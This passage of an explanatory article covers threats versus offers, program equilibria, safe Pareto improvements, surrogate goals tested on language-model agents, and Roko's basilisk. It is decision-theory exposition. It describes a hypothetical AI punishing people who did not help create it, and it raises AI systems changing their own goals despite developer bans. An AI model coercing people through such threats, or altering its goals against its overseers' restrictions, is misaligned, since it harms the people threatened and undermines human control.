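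Another candidate is what the other party would do if he knew that nothing could influence her. A landlord would still evict a tenant who was never going to pay, because he wants to let the flat to someone else. In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, eviction for this reason does not count as a threat. Derek Parfit drew a similar line in 1984 for statements of the form "I will do X unless you do Y". He called such a statement a warning if doing X would not be worse for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both parties.

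This second baseline gives no clear answer about the $10. The proposer would offer her almost nothing if he knew she would accept anything, but $5 if he knew she would reject anything less. She could not be influenced in either case, so the baseline depends on which fixed response one imagines.

This standard also rewards blackmailers for changing what they want. A blackmailer who has made himself enjoy revenge would punish his victim even if he knew that she would never pay, so by this standard he is only giving a warning. The post therefore also considers how the blackmailer came to be this way. A driver should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but if somebody made himself behave like a boulder because he expected drivers to swerve, they should treat him as a threat.

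| Case | Baseline: no interaction | Baseline: he knows nothing could influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer who dislikes carrying out his threat | threat | threat |
| Distant partner who gives only if she gives | offer | offer |
| Landlord who evicts for unpaid rent | no threat | no threat |
| Proposer who demands $9 of $10 | offer | unclear |
| Blackmailer who has made himself enjoy revenge | threat | no threat, unless his history counts |

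Judging by history requires the target to know why the other party wants what he now wants, which she can rarely infer about a stranger in another galaxy. A third baseline, the fair division, does count against the demand for $9. But it requires both parties to agree on what is fair, and the two AI systems with 100 units to divide went to war because they disagreed about that.

### What programs can secure by reading each other

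Game theorists have studied mutual commitment through program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only her own. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection. But a single extra space in one program makes both defect.

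Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a sturdier program in 2014. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other instead of waiting for each other forever. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If a proof of this exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each program cooperates when it finds that proof.

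But programs can also lead to many outcomes other than cooperation. According to a folk theorem, a program equilibrium can produce any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the other were trying to minimize her payoff.

In the twins' dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Suppose the first player's program cooperates 60% of the time with a program that always cooperates, and always defects against anything else. The second player gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 by submitting the cooperative program and at most 1 otherwise, so she submits it. The first player then gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The threat to defect enforces this lopsided bargain just as it would enforce a fair one. In the blackmail game, the theorem likewise allows both the outcome without a threat and the outcome in which the target pays.

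Reading source code also doesn't guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium, since each must write her program before she sees the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. Each side expects the other's program to insist on its favourite slot but yield to a program that never budges. So both submit programs that never budge, and both get 0.

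### Making conflict cheaper without settling who wins

The two sides could agree to make every outcome less harmful instead of trying to agree on which equilibrium to play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as fighting would.

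Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct one for a version of Chicken. The second player has an extra move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and herself 0. She would never choose it alone, because she always does better by swerving. The two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and then do what the table specifies:

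| On the papers | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | second concedes, first pays her 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | second concedes, first pays her 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | second concedes, first pays her 4 |

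Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the players' reasons for daring or swerving, so they should write on the papers whatever they would have done in the original game. Two players who each expect the other to swerve could never agree on a fixed division, but both can accept this arrangement.

A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. An AI agent makes Bob's decisions, and Bob gives it the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100,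 which it cares about exactly as much as preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and is just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob loses nothing.

In the blackmail game, a surrogate goal would change the target's payoff after a refusal from −10 to 0 and leave the blackmailer's at −10, while the target's agent would still bargain as if it stood to lose 10. The target can give the blackmailer a positive reason to switch to threatening the surrogate by choosing one where he loses slightly less if he carries out the threat. Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, the surrogate leaves him no worse off, so he has no reason to commit against it.

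The threatener must believe that the target's agent really has the surrogate goal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers a threatener who thinks it is a ruse. He will threaten the original goal instead, and the target is no worse off than before, provided her agent still responds to such threats normally. The agent must also give in to threats against the surrogate goal as often as to threats against the original one. For example, if the agent cared less about burned money, Alice would go back to advertisements.

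If conflict does less harm, the parties might also be tempted to demand more, as insurance can tempt people to take risks. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects others to take part only if an agent's participation does not raise its demands. The agent may therefore have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its own goals could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal.

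Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on older language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using 101 invented threats. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. The models did much better when they detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the translation in a separate conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. Further training on examples worked about equally well, but it changed the models' behaviour more when there was no threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might respond to hostile advertisements with its own campaign. It is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be.

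In program games, players can build the improvement into their programs. Each program has a default way of playing, and if the defaults clash, the programs switch to a better outcome that both allow. For example, the two assistants could agree to meet in the third slot whenever their choices differ. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have no reason to avoid such programs if they are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The players must still choose among the possible improvements, which could bring back the original dispute. Under a further assumption of the same kind, each player can count on at least the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient outcome.

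This minimum is 1 for each assistant. In the blackmail game, an outcome is efficient if the blackmailer makes no threat or the target pays, so the guarantee limits the target's loss to 1, the amount she would lose by giving in. Safe Pareto improvements can therefore spare two stubborn parties the loss of 10 each, but they don't stop the blackmailer from taking the target's money. The assumption about punishment may also fail in a commitment race, where somebody could commit early to punishing anyone who renegotiates.

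DiGiovanni discusses a gap that Oesterheld found in the argument for using safe Pareto improvements. Such an improvement leaves everyone better off than if their representatives had played the original game, but not necessarily better off than under whatever other instructions they might have given those representatives.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. In a 2010 post on LessWrong, Roko Mijic suggested that even an otherwise benevolent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but did not help, because expecting punishment would make them help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the forum for five years. He rejected the argument, but feared that it would distress readers and that some variant of it might work.

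An AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would not punish people for not helping, because punishment could not change whether they had helped. An AI that chose policies could have a reason to punish, but only if people helped because they correctly predicted its policy. If they ignore the threat, punishing them uses resources and gains the AI nothing.

This reply assumes that the AI would adapt its policy to the policies of the people it threatens. An AI that punished regardless would still punish people who ignored it, as the stubborn blackmailer carries out his threat against a refuser. Yudkowsky's other reply, which doesn't need that assumption, is that the threat could work only if people knew far more about the future AI than they do. Someone who can't tell whether the future AI would punish her will behave the same way in either case, so the AI gains nothing by punishing. She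 can also imagine AIs that would punish people for helping, so the two threats cancel out, as opposite demands do in acausal trade.

### Norms instead of bargains

In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch advises both people who worry about such threats and would-be traders to think about widely shared norms rather than one distant agent. An agent can also have some influence on those norms by refusing certain kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes. Critch's main candidates for these norms concern respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home or visiting a civilisation's planet.

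Norms like these could supply a baseline. If most agents agree that nobody may cross a boundary without consent, then backing a demand with a threat to cross one is blackmail, while refusing to send help across it is not. Agents who agreed on this before they met would have less reason to race to commit first. But Critch does not think such norms are self-enforcing, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them. A very powerful agent may also see little to gain from norms that mainly protect the weak. Such a norm would also not settle how two strangers should divide $10.
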